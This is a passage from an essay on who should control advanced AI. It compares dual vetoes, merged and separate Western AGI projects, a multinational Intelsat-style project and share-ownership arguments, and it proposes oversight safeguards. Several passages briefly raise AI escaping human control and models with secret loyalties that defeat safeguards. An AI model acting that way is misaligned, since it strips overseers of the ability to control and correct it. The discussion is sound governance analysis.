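People with a veto also block good ideas. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, modelled this for managers who mean well but sometimes misjudge a project. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed uses of an AI system are good and 10 are bad, and each decider approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. On average, a single decider approves 81 good uses and 2 bad ones. If two independent deciders must both approve, about 73 good uses and 0.4 bad ones get through.

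The second veto therefore blocks about eight good uses and 1.6 bad ones. It is worth having if a bad use does at least five times as much harm as a good use does good. A new chatbot feature would rarely meet that condition, but giving an AI system control of weapons easily could. This favours reserving the dual veto for a few dangerous steps. It should also apply only to decisions to proceed, because if both sides had to consent to a shutdown, either could keep a dangerous system running.

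The table also treats all abuses as equally harmful, which biases the comparison against the three companies. If each company has a 0.2 chance of abusing its power, the expected number of abuses is 0.6, three times that of a single project. But each company would have rivals with similar AI, who might expose it or fight back. If those rivals could keep the damage from each abuse below a third of what a single project could do, the three companies would be safer overall.

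Rivals might well manage that against a company that tried to rig an election, but they could do much less about one that released a system able to design biological weapons or lost control of its AI. In those cases every additional developer adds to the danger, and the figure of 0.49 deserves more weight.

A veto can also come too late. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government may be unable to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments could reverse the growth of company influence, but that the creation of such a model would be almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, the government's consent has to come before training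 starts. A veto over the release of a finished model would not cover its use inside the company.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares merging Western AGI development into a single project with keeping it divided, in terms of racing, concentration of power and security against theft.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, though its own teams might still compete. Regulation could also slow the race without a merger. Competition has benefits too, since rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling America's chips could lengthen its lead and give it time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large American project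 might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it harder to pause.

A merged project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks the government could protect several companies well enough. A sceptic could reply that a thief would only need to breach the least protected company.

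Forethought sees the clearest difference between the arrangements in how much they concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president has more time for one project than for five. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But the project would follow those rules only as long as its leaders chose to, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

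Existing surveillance systems offer some support for this. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that in centralised systems fewer institutions can veto what the executive does, which leaves formal oversight open to capture. But it also finds a danger in fragmented systems, such as Flock Safety's privately run network of number-plate cameras, which is harder to dismantle because nobody controls all of it.

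Forethought tentatively concludes that merging is probably worse because it concentrates power, but warns against being very confident that merging would be good. The conclusion depends partly on Forethought's estimate that the risk of AI escaping human control and causing a catastrophe is below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a developer that would be freer to pause.

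They also think that how well either option is carried out matters more than the number of projects. A merged project could be limited to the first stage of training and to safety tests, with private companies doing the rest. Companies could instead remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. These two designs are closer to each other than either is to an unregulated race or a secret monopoly.

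### Whether a developer could end up ruling

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the more extreme possibility that, if AI systems improved themselves very quickly, the first project to build AGI might gain enough of an advantage to become, in effect, a world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely developer to reach that position, because the company's home government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over once the company's power becomes obvious. A government project faces no stronger power at home, although foreign countries could threaten it with war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment.

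This seems right as long as the government notices in time and is not part of the plan. It also leaves open how the company would rule if the plan succeeded. Forethought thinks the outcome could easily be a dictatorship, because company boards are not designed to govern political power and a chief executive with superhuman AI could outwit or ignore them. In the same note, Forethought therefore prefers a government-led project, with several democracies in charge, if this scenario is likely enough to plan for.

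A company's lower chance of becoming a world government has to be weighed against the worse outcome if it did. Suppose a company had a 1% chance of becoming a world government and a national project had a 3% chance. If the company would then become a dictatorship every time and the national project half the time, the risk of dictatorship would be 1% for the company and 1.5% for the national project. Slightly different guesses could reverse the order, so the argument about world government is not enough to decide which should own the technology.

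### MacAskill's international project

Writing for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project that several democracies would run together. He models it on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to develop AGI and ban larger training runs outside the project without its approval.

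The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide everyday matters. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whose instructions it should follow, would need a two-thirds vote and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The United States could block those decisions but not make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that giving partners a say in only a few matters is meant to make the plan acceptable to Washington and limit bureaucracy.

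A rule like this can work better than two vetoes. If each of the nine founders independently had a 20% chance of supporting an abuse, six or more would support it only about 0.3% of the time. If each likewise had a 90% chance of supporting a good decision, at least six would support it about 99% of the time. But allies are not independent, because several of them rely on the United States for their defence, and it could pressure all of them at once.

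The greater danger is that the United States takes over the project after building AGI. MacAskill would divide the model's encrypted files among the founding countries, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed. He would also put half of the computing power outside the United States and let the leaders of every founding country shut down the project's data centres. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the United States might refuse the shutdown switches. As a milder alternative, each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

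MacAskill tentatively thinks this is the best feasible option. Compared with regulated companies, it would reduce racing and leave more time to make AI safe. Compared with a purely American project, it would make dictatorship less likely and have more legitimacy. But he worries that such an unusual body might decide badly, or concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. According to the Forethought footnotes, he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it less likely that AI will dramatically speed up its own development, and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make it safe. Forethought does not plan to continue the work.

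*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership between companies and a group of American allies, with an international agency monitoring each country's own regulation. Countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The agency would provide an outside check on the partnership, but the arrangement would still depend on whether the governments that control the chips were willing to enforce the rules against themselves.

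### Owning shares and controlling the company

Another of Bostrom's arguments for private companies is that many people around the world could own them. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. For an American national project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. The coefficient is then one minus the American share of the world's population, or 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

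The figure for shareholders is a rough guess, made by taking the coefficient for wealth, 0.89, and adding a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. It also describes shares in general, and an AI company might have fewer owners. If national security rules barred foreigners from owning shares, unequal ownership among Americans would push the company's figure above 0.96. In the company's favor, Bostrom notes that taxes on its profits would spread the benefits more widely, and that assuming Americans have equal influence over a national project is generous to the project.

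A bigger problem is that the comparison measures ownership, while the danger comes from control. A Gini coefficient for control of SpaceX, where Musk can outvote everyone else, would be almost exactly 1. Anthropic, with its seven founders and its trustees, would score almost the same. Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely too, but one of his examples includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If all other shares had one vote each, a founder with 0.1% of the shares could outvote everyone else.

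The Gini coefficient is also a poor measure of control because it barely distinguishes dictatorship from democracy. A national project that obeyed one person would score almost exactly 1, and one that answered equally to all 340 million Americans would score 0.96. Forethought suggests counting how many people have a say, in powers of ten. On that scale, going from one person to 100 million is a gain of eight, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only about one more.

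By that measure, a national project under real democratic control does far better than a company controlled by one founder, and a company whose votes are widely spread could do better still. But the country's 340 million citizens would count for little if the project were secret and voters could not judge it. Bostrom's figures are some evidence about who would receive the money, but they give no reason to think that today's AI companies spread power more widely than a government would.

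### A procedure for judging a proposal

These comparisons suggest some questions to ask about any plan for controlling advanced AI, in roughly this order:

1. Which abuses would do the most damage? The list should include using the AI to take or keep power, and hiding evidence that it is unsafe, as well as stealing money.
2. Who could commit each one? The answer should name the people who can copy the model, change its instructions or run it at scale, whatever the organisation chart says about them.
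3. Whose agreement would they need, and what might make those people agree? Shared profits, jobs, threats and reliance on the same information all raise the correlation.
4. If the abuse went ahead, who would find out, how soon, and what could they still do about it?
5. Which useful things would the safeguards prevent or delay?
6. Would the realistic alternative do better, including during a war or another emergency?

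Suppose a government buys 10% of an AI company and must approve each new model before release. Releases would then be subject to a dual veto, but the company's leaders could still misuse a model internally without anyone else's approval. The government would also lose money by blocking a release, which would make its veto less independent of the company's. Requiring approval before training and before internal use would address the first weakness, and giving the shares to an independent fund would reduce the second. Neither change would secure the company's own veto if the government could still have the chief executive dismissed.

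### Safeguards that help under any owner

Oversight by people who gain nothing from the project's success reduces the risk of corruption and capture, whether a company, a government or a group of countries runs it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. Such a team could still come under pressure if the project's director appointed it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent bodies with subpoena power, which could compel a company or ministry to hand over documents. A legislature could appoint the members for fixed terms and forbid them to own shares in AI companies or take jobs there soon after leaving.

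Outside auditors make it more likely that someone will discover an abuse. They would need a legal right, which the AI evaluator METR lacks, to see internal models and records of who used them. If the auditors use AI to search those records, it should be a different model from the one they are inspecting. For a secret project, they would need security clearances from an office that the project's leaders do not control.

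Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors miss. The law should protect people who report any serious misuse of AI, and give staff on classified work somewhere outside the project to take their evidence. These protections matter more as AI replaces people who could object.

Dividing access means that nobody acting alone can copy the model, change its hidden instructions or use its full power. Bostrom describes a version for countries, in which several governments hold cryptographic keys and the data centres run only while enough of those governments keep sending a signal. A company could use the same idea by requiring approval from its security staff, its safety staff and an outside body. Developers would also have to check the model for secret loyalties, because these would defeat all of these arrangements.

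These safeguards could also be too slow. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, quoted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks which evolved over centuries for human institutions will keep working when huge numbers of AI workers act very quickly. For example, a committee that meets once a month cannot stop an abuse that is carried out in an afternoon. For the most dangerous uses, the system itself would have to refuse to proceed until the required people had approved, and treat any delay in their approval as a no.
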